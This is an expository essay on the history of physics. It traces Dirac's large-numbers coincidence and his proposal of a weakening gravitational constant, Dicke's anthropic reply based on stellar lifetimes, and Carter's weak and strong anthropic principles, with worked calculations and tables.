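# Dirac's large-numbers coincidence and Dicke's anthropic explanation

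## The large numbers and Dirac's case that gravity weakens

Dirac's large-numbers coincidence is the rough agreement between two enormous numbers, one from atomic physics and one from cosmology. The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, measured in a unit of time natural to atoms, is about 10⁴⁰. In 1937 the English physicist Paul Dirac argued that chance could not explain this agreement, and that gravity must therefore weaken as the universe ages. The American physicist Robert Dicke answered in 1961 that observers can exist only after stars have made carbon and while stars still shine, and that anyone alive in that period should expect the two numbers to be similar. Brandon Carter, a theoretical physicist, built the anthropic principle on Dicke's argument in 1974. Dirac's and Dicke's explanations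 lead to different predictions about what astronomers should measure.

### The numbers

The numerical value of a quantity with units depends on the units chosen. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, and there is no physical reason to prefer either figure. In an early 1970s interview with Peat and Buckley, in *Paul Adrian Maurice Dirac*, Dirac called the year "quite artificial" because it depends on our solar system. Comparing quantities from distant parts of physics requires dimensionless numbers, such as the ratio of two forces, whose values are the same in any units.

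The force ratio is easy to compute. Both forces fall off with the square of the distance, so the distance cancels and leaves

γ = e² / (G m M).

Here e is the charge of the electron, in units that make e²/r² the electric force at distance r; G is the gravitational constant; m is the mass of the electron and M that of the proton. The numerator is 2.31 × 10⁻²⁸ joule-metres. The denominator is (6.674 × 10⁻¹¹) × (9.109 × 10⁻³¹) × (1.673 × 10⁻²⁷), or 1.02 × 10⁻⁶⁷ joule-metres. Their ratio is 2.3 × 10³⁹. In ergs and centimetres, the numerator and denominator are both a billion times larger, so the ratio is the same.

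Dirac measured the age of the universe in atomic units of time, each equal to e²/mc³, where c is the speed of light. One unit is the time light takes to cross the classical radius of an electron, or 9.4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Dirac called the time since the expansion of the universe began the epoch. The present epoch is 4.36 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or 4.6 × 10⁴⁰ atomic units.

That is twenty times the force ratio, a difference of little more than one power of ten in forty. In this debate, two numbers count as agreeing if they differ by at most a few powers of ten, or orders of magnitude.

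A third number, the count of protons in the visible universe, is roughly the square of either of the other two. Dirac put it at 10⁷⁸, and later estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰. The astronomer Harrison, in *The cosmic numbers*, wrote it as the product of the force ratio and the ratio of the universe's size to a particle's. The modern figures agree, since 2.3 × 10³⁹ times 4.6 × 10⁴⁰ is about 10⁸⁰. Carter later derived the relation from ordinary cosmology.

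Others had explored such numbers before Dirac. In 1919 the mathematician Hermann Weyl found that the electric force between two electrons is about 4 × 10⁴² times the gravitational force, and guessed that the universe's radius exceeds the electron's by the same factor (Ray, Mukhopadhyay and Ghosh, 2007, *Large Number Hypothesis*). The astronomer Arthur Eddington identified this ratio of forces with the square root of the number of particles in the universe, and tried to deduce all the constants of nature by pure reasoning.

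### From a coincidence to a law

Dirac started from Eddington's programme. In *The Cosmological Constants*, a short letter to *Nature*, Dirac (1937) allowed that Eddington was probably right in substance about the smaller dimensionless numbers, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which is about 1,840. One can imagine a theory whose equations yield a number of that size, but a number like 10³⁹ seemed to Dirac to need "some entirely different type of explanation". He suggested that the force ratio is huge because the universe is old. A future theory would then have to derive only the modest coefficients that relate the large numbers to one another, not 10³⁹ itself.

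Dirac set out the reasoning more fully in *A new basis for cosmology* in 1938. The force ratio and the epoch have no known connection, and each could apparently have had any value, yet both are around 10³⁹. He argued that chance is a poor explanation for this, so there is presumably some deep connection between cosmology and atomic theory. Such a connection is a law and must hold at all times. Since the epoch increases as the universe ages, the force ratio must increase with it. When the epoch reaches 10⁵⁰ in the distant future, the force ratio will also be of the order of 10⁵⁰.

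Dirac measured everything in atomic units, in which the charges and masses of particles are constant by construction. G is then the only part of the force ratio that can vary, and it must fall as 1/t, where t is the age of the universe. At the present age, G would decrease by about seven parts in a hundred billion each year, far more than later measurements allow.

If G is constant, the two numbers agree only around the present, as the cosmologist Narlikar (1983) pointed out in *Cosmologies with Variable Gravitational Constant*. When the universe was one second old, the epoch was 10²³, sixteen powers of ten short of the force ratio, and in the far future it will exceed the ratio by an ever wider margin. A physicist who keeps G constant therefore has to accept that we happen to live near the time when the numbers match. Dirac's argument is strong because his law avoids this awkward coincidence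 by making the agreement permanent. He also had a more general reason to expect laws to change. In his lecture *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics*, Dirac (1939) argued that the laws of nature were probably very different at the beginning of time.

Dirac's argument has gaps. A permanent agreement does not require a changing G, because the cosmic number might be constant. Harrison gave the example of the steady-state theory, in which the universe expands but new matter keeps its appearance the same. Its expansion rate never changes, so the length and time derived from that rate keep a constant ratio to atomic scales. The steady-state theory is no longer attractive, since it has trouble with the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from a hot early universe. G also need not be the part of the force ratio that varies. The physicist George Gamow proposed that electric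 charge grows instead, but Harrison reported in 1972 that the spectra of quasars and distant galaxies excluded this. Finally, Dirac took it almost for granted that the agreement cannot be peculiar to our own time. This assumption proved the most vulnerable, and it is the one Dicke attacked.

### Does the choice of unit matter?

A sceptic might suspect that Dirac found his agreement by picking a convenient unit, since several units of time can be built from the constants of atomic physics and the age of the universe is a different number in each. Dirac answered this objection by listing six such units. The table gives his values for their lengths, where h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π. It also adds the age of the universe in each unit, taken as 13.8 billion years and rounded to one significant figure.

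| Atomic unit of time | Length relative to e²/mc³ | Age of the universe in this unit |
|---|---|---|
| e²/mc³ | 1 | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| e²/Mc³ | 0.0005 | 9 × 10⁴³ |
| h/mc² | 850 | 5 × 10³⁷ |
| h/Mc² | 0.46 | 1 × 10⁴¹ |
| ħ/mc² | 137 | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| ħ/Mc² | 0.074 | 6 × 10⁴¹ |

Dirac replied that his unit lies near the geometric mean of the six, and that any other choice changes the epoch by at most a few powers of ten. The force ratio similarly depends on which particles are chosen. It is about 1,800 times larger for two electrons than for an electron and a proton, and smaller by the same factor for two protons.

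The reply is fair, though there is more freedom in choosing the ages and force ratios than it sounds. The ages in the table span six powers of ten, as do the possible force ratios, and the least favourable pair, 9 × 10⁴³ and 10³⁶, differ by nearly eight. Even that rough agreement calls for comment when the numbers run to forty digits. But the factor of twenty between the standard pair has no significance, and there is no reason to expect the agreement to hold as an exact equation. Dirac did not expect it to, and noted that his principle could not exclude slowly varying factors such as the logarithm of the epoch. He left them out to keep the theory definite.

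His 1938 paper also contains a numerical error. From the astronomer Edwin Hubble's data on receding galaxies, Dirac took the age of the universe to be 2 × 10⁹ years, which he gave as 7 × 10³⁸ in units of e²/mc³. But 2 × 10⁹ years is 6.3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and dividing by 9.4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds gives 6.7 × 10³⁹, about ten times as much. This is more than a misprint, because his figure for the expansion rate a few pages later, 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹, is the reciprocal of the wrong number. The error does not affect the argument, because the printed age is about a third of the force ratio and the corrected age is about three times it, so the agreement is equally good.

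### Matter created, then conserved

Dirac generalised from the two numbers to all the large ones. In the 1937 letter he proposed that every number of the order of 10³⁹ in physics is, apart from a simple coefficient, equal to t, and every number of the order of 10⁷⁸ equal to t². In 1938 he proposed more broadly that simple mathematical relations, with coefficients of order one, connect any two of the very large dimensionless numbers in nature. If some of them change with the epoch, all must. According to the historian of science Kragh (2015), in *Gravitation and the earth sciences*, Dirac called this his fundamental principle at the time and coined the name "large numbers hypothesis" only in 1972.

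The number of protons in the universe is of the order of 10⁷⁸, so in 1937 Dirac concluded that the number of protons and neutrons grows as t². In a universe two billion years old, that means one new particle a year for every billion already there. Dirac conceded that neither theory nor experiment gave any evidence for this, but he thought the physics of the time was too imperfect to rule out so small an effect. He left open whether the new particles appear everywhere or only inside stars.

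Within the year he had changed his mind. The 1938 paper still allowed that no experiment excluded creation, but Dirac now found it too hard to fit into theoretical physics to be worth considering without a definite need. So he assumed that matter is conserved and asked how the universe must then expand. Let f(t) be the distance between two neighbouring galaxies. The Hubble rate H, the fractional rate at which the universe expands, is f′/f, where f′ is the rate of change of f. If no matter appears or vanishes, the average density falls as 1/f³. In atomic units the Hubble rate and the density are both extremely small, so their reciprocals are very large numbers, and on the hypothesis the two must stay in proportion:

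1/f³ ∝ f′/f, hence f² f′ = constant, hence f ∝ t^(1/3).

Distances grow as the cube root of the epoch.

The step that equates density and expansion rate is the loosest in the paper. In atomic units, Dirac's density for luminous matter was 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and his Hubble rate was 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹, which differ by a factor of 200,000. He expected unseen matter to account for a few powers of ten and the uncertainty of units to account for the rest. With the slip corrected, the factor shrinks to about 20,000. The expansion law depends on this agreement, which is much rougher than the original one.

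In this model protons are no longer created, but the proton count still grows as t² because more of them come into view. The radius of the region from which light has had time to arrive grows as t, so its volume grows as t³. Since the density falls as 1/t, the number of protons inside that region grows as t².

If f grows as t^(1/3), then H = 1/(3t), and the universe is only a third as old as a constant speed of recession would suggest. Its age falls from two billion years to about 700 million, less than the age of the Earth that geologists had calculated from radioactive decay. Dirac replied in a single sentence that a thorough application of his ideas would make radioactive decay faster in the past. He did not show why, but the reason is easy to reconstruct. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, or 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ atomic units, a very large dimensionless number that ought to grow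 with the epoch. If decay rates fall as 1/t and the universe is now 700 million years old, a rock that seems two billion years old could have formed when the universe was 40 million years old. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the geologists' measurements only if decay rates have changed, and Dirac had no independent evidence that they had.

Dirac also concluded from the same rule that space cannot be finite, because a finite universe with conserved matter would contain a fixed and very large number of protons, and a large number that never changes contradicts the hypothesis. A similar argument rules out negatively curved space, which leaves only flat space. He also concluded that the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that can speed up the expansion, must be exactly zero, because if it were tiny, its reciprocal would be another large constant. Few principles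 in cosmology settle so much from so little, which is probably a reason to be more wary of this one.

Dirac did not want to give up general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which G is constant. He therefore introduced two measures of distance and time, one for atoms and one for planets and galaxies. The second is the atomic measure multiplied by the epoch, t, and in it G does not change. In this measure the time since the beginning is t²/2, and distances between galaxies grow as the two-thirds power of that time. When Dirac put this law into Einstein's equations, the result was a universe with no pressure. He took this as support for his theory, since the real pressure of radiation in space is tiny compared with the density of matter. Edward Milne, an English astrophysicist, had already worked with two scales of time and a changing G, but in his cosmology G increased.

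### Jordan, and Dirac's return

Few people took the theory up. By Kragh's count, other papers cited the 1938 article only six times before 1947 and no more than twenty times by 1957. The exception was Pascual Jordan in Germany, who defended a weakening G from 1937 until his death in 1980 and was for a long time its only advocate. Jordan kept the idea, which Dirac had dropped, that the quantity of matter grows, and he proposed that new matter appears as whole stars. Dubois and Füzfa (2019), in *On the diversity of stationary cosmologies*, explain his idea that a star of the right mass and radius takes no net energy to create, because its negative gravitational energy can exactly cancel the energy of its mass. They judge the account vague and without rigorous mathematical support. Jordan's more lasting contribution came later, when he and his collaborators in Hamburg replaced the constant G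 with a field that can vary in space and time. This work developed much of the basis for the theory of gravity that Dicke published with his student Carl Brans in 1961.

Dirac left cosmology alone for decades, apart from a brief reply to Dicke in 1961, and returned to it in 1973. In *Long range forces and broken symmetries*, published that year, he proposed to accommodate the varying G by reviving Weyl's geometry, in which a length can change when carried around a closed loop. He also brought back matter creation, and *The Large Numbers Hypothesis in Cosmology*, by Dubois, Füzfa and Lambert, describes the two forms he considered. In additive creation, new matter appears uniformly throughout space, and so mostly between the galaxies, while in multiplicative creation it appears where matter already exists, in proportion to the amount there.

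The two measures of 1938 now became two metrics, or rules for the interval between events. Atomic clocks and instruments measure intervals in the atomic metric, while Einstein's equations hold in the other, the Einstein metric. The kind of creation determines how the ratio between them changes. With the speed of light set to one, G times the mass of the Sun is a length, which is constant in the Einstein metric. In atomic units, G falls as 1/t. Under additive creation the Sun gains practically no particles, so this length also falls as 1/t in atomic units. Under multiplicative creation the number of particles in the Sun increases as t², so the length grows as t. The ratio of an Einstein interval to an atomic one must therefore rise as t in the additive theory and fall as 1/t in the multiplicative theory, a result Narlikar also gives.

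Planetary orbits have a fixed size in the Einstein metric, so an astronomer with an atomic clock should see the solar system slowly contract if creation is additive and expand if it is multiplicative. Dirac looked to observations, such as the timing of radar signals that pass close to the Sun, to decide between them. Chin and Stothers (1975), in *Solar test of Dirac's large number hypothesis*, found that additive creation contradicts known facts about the Sun and multiplicative creation does not. Dirac wrote in 1974 that he had "great confidence" in the hypothesis. But it is hard to test as a whole because it permits the solar system either to shrink or to grow. Narlikar also warned that no measurement of a changing G can be interpreted in Dirac's theory until one specifies how the two metrics are related.

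## Dicke's answer: observers exist only while stars shine

Dirac's inference from a coincidence to a law works only if the present is a typical moment in the universe's history. Dicke, an experimental physicist at Princeton, objected that it cannot be typical, because someone must be alive to compare the numbers, and life is not possible at every age of the universe.

### From a passing remark to an argument

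Dicke was at first sympathetic to Dirac's view. *The Experimental Basis of Einstein's Theory* (2011), the text of a talk Dicke gave in 1957 at a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, lists three explanations for the large numbers. The first is that they are an accident, which Dicke guessed ninety per cent of physicists believed. The second is Eddington's, which Dicke unkindly summarized as the view that sufficiently complicated mathematics can make things fit. The third is Dirac's, that only the age of the universe is accidental and the other large numbers derive from it. Dicke said that this last view "appeals to me". He reviewed indirect evidence from old rocks, the Moon and the heat of the Earth's interior, and found nothing that ruled out stronger gravity in the past.

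In other papers of the same year, Dicke noticed the weak point. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, quotes his remark that the present age of the universe "is not random but conditioned by biological factors". Dicke made it in passing, in papers about other subjects, and nobody took it up. Eddington had a similar thought in 1934, while discussing whether the order in the universe is a rare fluctuation in an otherwise dead world. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, quotes Eddington's comment that 1934 was not a random date, since it fell in a period when there were beings able to speculate about the universe. But Dicke seems to have been the first to apply the idea to Dirac's numbers.

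Dicke gave a fuller version in a lecture in Washington in April 1958, which Bettini considers the clearest. He pointed out that the near equality of the two numbers today does not by itself imply that gravity changes. "It is also necessary to assume that *now* is a random time," he said, and then showed why it is not.

Dicke supposed that the universe began as hydrogen about 12 billion years ago. A planet like the Earth could not form until stars had made heavier elements and scattered them through space. He found it difficult to estimate how long this took, but thought a billion years was a reasonable minimum. Cosmologists have since concluded that the early universe also contained helium, but practically no carbon, so this step of his argument still holds.

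Life also needs a hot star nearby, and stars burn out. Dicke guessed that a fifth of the universe's hydrogen was already gone. A star of ten solar masses burns its hydrogen quickly, while a star of a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about a hundred times as long as the Sun. A much smaller body never becomes hot enough for nuclear reactions. The longest life of a star is therefore very roughly 10¹⁴ years, which Dicke took as the latest time for observers. Anyone who measures the age of the universe must do so between these limits. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in what people observe that comes from the conditions observers need to exist.

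The 1958 argument was incomplete because it gave only a range of dates in years, which does not explain why the age of the universe should resemble the ratio of two forces. Dicke completed the argument in a letter to *Nature* on 4 November 1961, "Dirac's Cosmology and Mach's Principle", by adding a formula for the lifetime of a star in which Dirac's large number appears. Kragh quotes the letter's best-known phrase, "carbon is required to make physicists". Ellis (2011), in an editorial note to Brandon Carter's 1974 paper, quotes its conclusion that the age of the universe is "limited by the criteria for the possible existence of physicists".

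### Why a star's lifetime contains the large number

Dicke used a slightly different pair of numbers from Dirac's. The first is the reciprocal of the gravitational coupling constant, GM²/ħc, where M is still the mass of the proton. This constant measures the strength of gravity between two protons and equals 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹, so its reciprocal is 1.7 × 10³⁸. The second number is the present age of the universe, which is 6 × 10⁴¹ in units of ħ/Mc² (7.0 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds).

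The formula for a main-sequence star, one that shines by fusing hydrogen in its core as the Sun does, is

lifetime ≈ (ħ/Mc²) ÷ (GM²/ħc).

If the unit of time is ħ/Mc², the star's lifetime is the reciprocal of the gravitational coupling constant. An observer who lives when the universe is about as old as a star can get will therefore find Dicke's two large numbers roughly equal, and G need not change.

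The formula follows from dividing the energy in a star's fuel by the rate at which the star radiates it. Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, does this for the large, bright stars that made most of the heavy elements. A version with measured values runs as follows. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, so a star of mass S, if it could burn all its hydrogen, would release about 0.007Sc². Its luminosity has a ceiling, the Eddington limit, at which the outward push of light on the star's electrons balances the inward pull of gravity on its protons:

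L = 4πGSMc/σ.

Here σ is the effective area that an electron presents to light, equal to (8π/3)(e²/mc²)², or 6.65 × 10⁻²⁹ square metres. The most massive stars shine fairly close to this limit. Dividing the energy by the luminosity gives

lifetime ≈ 0.007σc/(4πGM).

The mass of the star cancels, and G is in the denominator. If gravity were weaker, a star could not hold itself together against so much light, so it would have to burn its fuel more slowly and last longer. The result is a lifetime of 1.0 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years. Dicke's shorter formula gives 7.0 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds divided by 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 4 million years. The two results are so close partly by luck, because the small fraction of mass that fusion releases almost cancels a factor of 180 that comes from the electron's charge and mass.

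### Four million years or ten trillion?

Four million years is about right for the most massive stars, but the universe is some 3,700 times older. The formula therefore does not predict the present age precisely, and some accounts make the fit sound better than it is. Carter calls the agreement "perfect" at a level of accuracy he admits is crude. He uses Planck units, in which G, c and ħ equal one and Dicke's formula becomes the inverse cube of the proton's mass. He rounds this to 10⁶⁰. The proton's mass is 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰ in these units, so the inverse cube is actually 2 × 10⁵⁷, while the age of the universe is 8 × 10⁶⁰. His full formula has an extra factor of about 16, but that raises the lifetime only to some 60 million years.

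Most of the gap disappears for a star like the Sun. The Sun is about 33,000 times fainter than the Eddington limit for its mass, and it will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it leaves the main sequence. Those two corrections raise the estimated lifetime from 3 million years to 10 billion. But the same physics gives lifetimes of around 10¹³ years for the smallest red dwarfs, which have less than a tenth of the Sun's mass. Stellar lifetimes range over more than six powers of ten, so the argument depends on which stars matter.

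The table converts the relevant times into Dirac's unit, e²/mc³, and compares them with his force ratio of 2.3 × 10³⁹.

| Time | Years | In Dirac's unit | Divided by the force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dicke's formula for a stellar lifetime | 4 million | 1 × 10³⁷ | 0.006 |
| Dicke's earliest time for observers | 1 billion | 3 × 10³⁹ | 1.5 |
| Lifetime of the Sun | 10 billion | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 15 |
| Present age of the universe | 13.8 billion | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 20 |
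| Lifetime of the smallest red dwarfs | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁴³ | 15,000 |
| Dicke's latest time for observers | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 150,000 |

The lower limit on the age is firm if observers need carbon, because they have to wait for stars to make it. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) concludes that an inhabited universe cannot be younger than the lifetime of its shortest-lived star. Dicke's billion years is a looser figure, but even this strict limit excludes the early universe, when the mismatch is worst. Evolution adds more time, and Carter notes that it took about half of the Sun's hydrogen-burning life to produce human beings. Dicke's formula omits that delay, which is one reason not to expect observers after only 4 million years.

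The upper limit is much looser. Any astronomers on planets around red dwarfs 10¹³ years from now would find that the age of the universe exceeded the force ratio by a factor of 15,000, and they might well see nothing that needed explaining. Dicke's condition that a star must still be shining allows for such observers, because it leaves a range of dates that covers five powers of ten. Dirac's force ratio lies just below the lower end of that range. *The Cosmic Coincidence as a Temporal Selection Effect* grants that Dicke's interval is loosely defined, but argues that it can still explain the coincidence without a new cosmology. That seems fair for numbers of forty digits, but only if "coincidence" means agreement to within several powers of ten.

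Defenders reply that the late universe will be a poor place for life even if a few stars still shine. Carter expects new stars to become rarer as the matter that could form them ends up in cold neutron stars and black holes. Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, argue similarly that the energy to sustain life will become scarce, and that life will be precarious and probably much rarer than today. This is convincing for stars like the Sun, which burn out in 10 billion years and need replacements, but less so for red dwarfs, the most common stars in our galaxy, which have hardly begun to use their fuel. To exclude planets around red dwarfs, defenders must also assume either that these stars rarely support observers or that some rule for weighting possible times of observation favours the early ones.

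### The weakness of gravity

Dicke's argument explains why the two large numbers are similar, but not why either is large. If the gravitational coupling constant were a hundred times smaller, stars would last about a hundred times longer, and observers living while those stars shone would find the same agreement between two larger numbers. Ellis quotes the astrophysicist Martin Rees as saying that life requires only that gravity be very weak. Rees suggested that if gravity were ten to a hundred times weaker still, there might be even more space and time for complex evolution.

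To explain why gravity is so weak, Dicke turned to Mach's principle, the loose idea that a body's inertia, its resistance to acceleration, depends on all the other matter in the universe. Newton observed that water in a spinning bucket has a curved surface, and took this as evidence that rotation is absolute. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach replied that nobody knows what would happen if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick.

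Peebles (2016) explains general relativity's partial answer in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957–1967*. A rotating shell of matter drags the space inside it around at a fraction of the shell's rotation rate. This fraction is roughly GM/(c²R), where M is the shell's mass and R is its radius. For the mass and radius of the observable universe, the fraction is close to one, so distant matter might determine what counts as not rotating here.

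One could use that relation to argue that G is small because the universe contains so much matter. This is the same link between the proton count and the other two large numbers. Dividing the age in units of ħ/Mc², 6 × 10⁴¹, by 10⁸⁰ protons gives 6 × 10⁻³⁹, the measured gravitational coupling constant. But this explanation only replaces one unexplained large number with another, and the relation holds for any universe that expands at about its escape velocity, whether or not Mach was right. Dicke conceded, as quoted by Kragh, that Mach's principle "may not be a very satisfactory answer".

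### Dicke's own weakening gravity

Three days before Dicke's letter appeared in *Nature*, the *Physical Review* published *Mach's Principle and a Relativistic Theory of Gravitation* (Brans and Dicke 1961), which modified general relativity to make it compatible with Mach's principle. In the modified theory, gravity can weaken. This is consistent with Dicke's letter, because his selection effect removes the coincidence as evidence that gravity weakens but does not show that gravity is constant. Kragh notes that in 1958 Dicke did not regard the selection effect as a clear alternative to changing constants.

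Dicke wanted a new theory because of Mach's principle. General relativity still distinguishes between rotating and not rotating in a universe with almost no matter, and according to Peebles, who worked in his group, Dicke found this unsatisfactory. Brans and Dicke, like Jordan, replaced the constant G with 1/φ, where φ is a varying field. Matter is the source of this field, so the strength of gravity anywhere depends on the matter elsewhere. In *Cosmology, Mach's principle and relativity*, Dicke (1963) described such fields as carrying an influence from distant matter into the laboratory.

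How strongly matter affects φ depends on a number w that the theory does not fix. The effect is proportional to 1/(3 + 2w), so for large w the field hardly varies and the theory approaches Einstein's. In a flat universe filled with pressureless matter, G is proportional to the age of the universe raised to the power −2/(4 + 3w). For w = 6 that power is −1/11, compared with −1 in Dirac's theory. Over the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed, G would have fallen by about a third under Dirac's law and by less than 4 per cent under the Brans–Dicke law with w = 6. Dicke's own guess, in Time's *Is Gravity Weakening?*, was 13 per cent.

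Because w is adjustable, a slow weakening is much harder to exclude than Dirac's. But the theory also predicts that the Sun bends light less, and that Mercury's orbit turns more slowly, than in Einstein's theory. Observations of Mercury agreed with Einstein unless a slight flattening of the Sun caused part of the motion. In 1967 Dicke and his colleague Mark Goldenberg reported such a flattening. In 1970 Dicke was confident enough to sign a wager on the tests of gravity with John Wheeler, the leading relativist at Princeton. Peebles reports that the much tighter tests since then continue to support Einstein's theory, as Wheeler had expected.

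### Dirac's reply

Dirac replied in a short letter that *Nature* printed directly after Dicke's. He objected that Dicke's explanation allowed habitable planets to exist only for a limited time, though he did not dispute that physicists need carbon or that carbon comes from stars. Under Dirac's own assumption, such planets could exist indefinitely and life need never end. He admitted that no decisive argument favored either assumption, but wrote, "I prefer the one that allows the possibility of endless life."

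In the passage Kragh quotes, Dirac did not explain how planets would remain habitable. Dicke's formula suggests part of an answer. If G is inversely proportional to the age of the universe, a star's lifetime grows in proportion to that age, so stars that form later last longer. Longer lifetimes alone would not supply the hydrogen for new stars, and stars of a given mass would dim as gravity weakened.

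Dirac already had this preference in 1933, four years before he published on the large numbers, when he wrote in private notes that the human race would live for ever and progress without limit. He called this an "article of faith" and an assumption he had to make for his peace of mind. According to Bettini, the cosmologist Dennis Sciama likewise thought that one of the chief merits of the steady-state theory was that life would evidently continue somewhere. But a hope about the distant future is not evidence about the strength of gravity, and Dirac's letter left Dicke's objection unanswered.

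Dicke later called his answer a "very conservative statement" in reply to a rather straightforward question. He thought it much less exciting than the idea Carter went on to consider, a natural selection of the constants of nature themselves.

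## Carter's weak and strong anthropic principles

Brandon Carter learned of Dirac's hypothesis as an undergraduate, from Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*. In *Numerical Coincidences and 'Tuning' in Cosmology*, Rees quotes Bondi calling the large-number coincidences "very striking" and the connection behind them "very mysterious". Carter came to think that ordinary physics could have predicted all the coincidences if physicists had taken account of their own position as observers.

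### From a preprint to a principle

Carter first tried to explain the coincidences in a preprint he wrote as a doctoral student at Cambridge, *The significance of numerical coincidences in nature* (Carter 1967). It derived the rough properties of stars and planets from six numbers: the strengths of three forces and three ratios of particle masses. Carter hoped to show that the lifetimes of stars connect atomic physics with the age of the universe, without supposing that gravity changes. But he left the lifetimes for a second part, and the preprint contained no argument about observers. According to Kragh, Carter learned of Dicke's work only in 1968, during a stay at Princeton.

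The second part became a talk at Princeton in February 1970. Bettini quotes from the unpublished notes, in which Carter already sorted the coincidences into three categories and introduced an "ensemble of universes". Other physicists took up the ideas before Carter published them. In 1973 Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking asked why the universe looks the same in every direction, and answered, "because we are here". Wheeler then asked Carter to say something for the record, and Carter did so that September in Cracow, at a meeting marking the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. The talk appeared in 1974 as *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*.

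### Against a Copernican dogma

At a meeting honouring Copernicus, Carter agreed that we should not assume without reason that we occupy the centre of the universe, but he objected to extending this into a "most questionable dogma" that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. Dirac had implicitly relied on this stronger claim by treating the present as a random moment.

The dogma took its most extreme form in the perfect cosmological principle, which holds that, on a large scale, the universe looks much the same from every place and at every time. Bondi and Thomas Gold based the steady-state theory on this principle in 1948. If the principle were true, no period would suit observers better than any other. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, gave Bondi and Gold some credit for stating the assumption openly, since it is most dangerous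 when people make it unconsciously.

Carter rejected the idea that our position in the universe cannot be privileged in any way, for two reasons. Observers need special conditions, such as a suitable temperature and chemistry, and the universe changes with time and varies from place to place. A point chosen at random would almost certainly lie in empty space, but it is not surprising that we live on a planet, where those conditions can exist.

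Carter's weak anthropic principle is that our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Location here means time as well as place. Carr (2022), in *The Anthropic Principle*, reproduces Carter's comparison with a descent of Mont Blanc in mist. The climbers had good maps but could not tell where they were on them until Carter's altimeter showed which contour line they were on. Similarly, we cannot work out from a theory of the universe what we should expect to see unless we also know where and when we are in it.

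The strong anthropic principle concerns the universe as a whole, whose constants and other basic properties "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some time in its history. The "must" expresses an inference from the fact that observers exist. As Lewis and Barnes stress, Carter did not mean that our existence causes the constants to have their values, or that anyone designed them. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler gave the same two names to different principles, and their strong version allows for a designer. Carter later regretted the word "anthropic" because his principle applies to any observers, not only humans.

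### Three coincidences, three kinds of prediction

Carter took three coincidences from Bondi's book, and each illustrates a different kind of prediction. All three involve the gravitational coupling constant, α = GM²/ħc = 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The table compares the predictions with modern values.

| Quantity | Prediction | Observed value | Basis of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protons and neutrons in a star | α^(−3/2) = 2 × 10⁵⁷ | 10⁵⁶ to 10⁵⁹ | Ordinary physics |
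| 1/H, in units of ħ/Mc² | α⁻¹ = 2 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | Weak principle |
| Protons in the visible universe | α⁻² = 3 × 10⁷⁶ | about 10⁸⁰ | Strong principle |

The predictions for 1/H and the proton count are both too low by a factor of a few thousand, because the universe is that much older than the stellar lifetime in Dicke's formula.

The mass of a star has nothing to do with observers. Jordan had thought that it needed a cosmological explanation, because the number of particles in a large star is roughly the 3/2 power of Dirac's large number. Carter replied in 1967 that Jordan had found the right power but the wrong reason. Suppose that a star contains N protons and has radius R. Its gas must be hot enough to resist gravity, so the thermal energy of each particle, kT, must be about GNM²/R. The pressure of the gas is then roughly NkT/R³, while the pressure of the light inside the star is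 roughly (kT)⁴/(ħc)³. Dividing the second pressure by the first and substituting for kT gives

light pressure ÷ gas pressure ≈ N²α³.

The radius cancels, and the ratio reaches one when N = α^(−3/2), which corresponds to about 1.9 times the mass of the Sun. In a much heavier body, the pressure of light dominates and makes it unstable, so a contracting cloud of gas keeps splitting or losing mass until its pieces are small enough for gas pressure to support them. Numerical factors raise the actual limit by up to a hundredfold.

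Carter applied Dicke's argument that observers exist only while stars shine to the Hubble rate, H. The argument gives the age of the universe, t, and H is about 1/t in a universe that is still expanding freely. Carter noticed an exception that Dicke had not mentioned. A closed universe eventually stops expanding and collapses, and H is far below 1/t when the universe is near its maximum size. We could live at such a time only if the lifetime of the universe were close to that of a star. Carter thought this less likely, because it would restrict the universe itself and not just our position in it. In 1983 Carter added that anyone who understood stars as well as astronomers do now could have predicted the order of magnitude of the expansion rate before Hubble discovered it.

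The remaining coincidence is that the average density of matter, ρ, is about H²/G. Given the Hubble rate, this is equivalent to Eddington's relation, in which the number of protons in the visible universe is about α⁻². In the model that Carter used, density and expansion obey the equation

H² = 8πGρ/3 − K,

where K measures the curvature of space. The coincidence fails if K is large and negative, because H² is then much greater than Gρ. Avoiding this is harder than it looks, since expansion dilutes matter faster than curvature. When distances double, ρ falls to an eighth of its value but K only to a quarter. If curvature is still unimportant after billions of years, it must have been extremely small at the start.

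Carter derived two limits on K from the existence of observers. If K is too large and positive, the universe collapses before stars can burn their fuel. If K is too large and negative, galaxies never form. Galaxies grew from regions slightly denser than average, which could start growing only once the universe had cooled enough to free matter from the pressure of radiation. If curvature had already been important by then, these regions would have expanded too fast for their own gravity to pull them back. Distances have since grown about 1,100-fold, so a curvature term that was a thousandth of the density term then would roughly equal it now. Curvature weak enough for galaxies to form is therefore roughly weak enough for the coincidence to hold.

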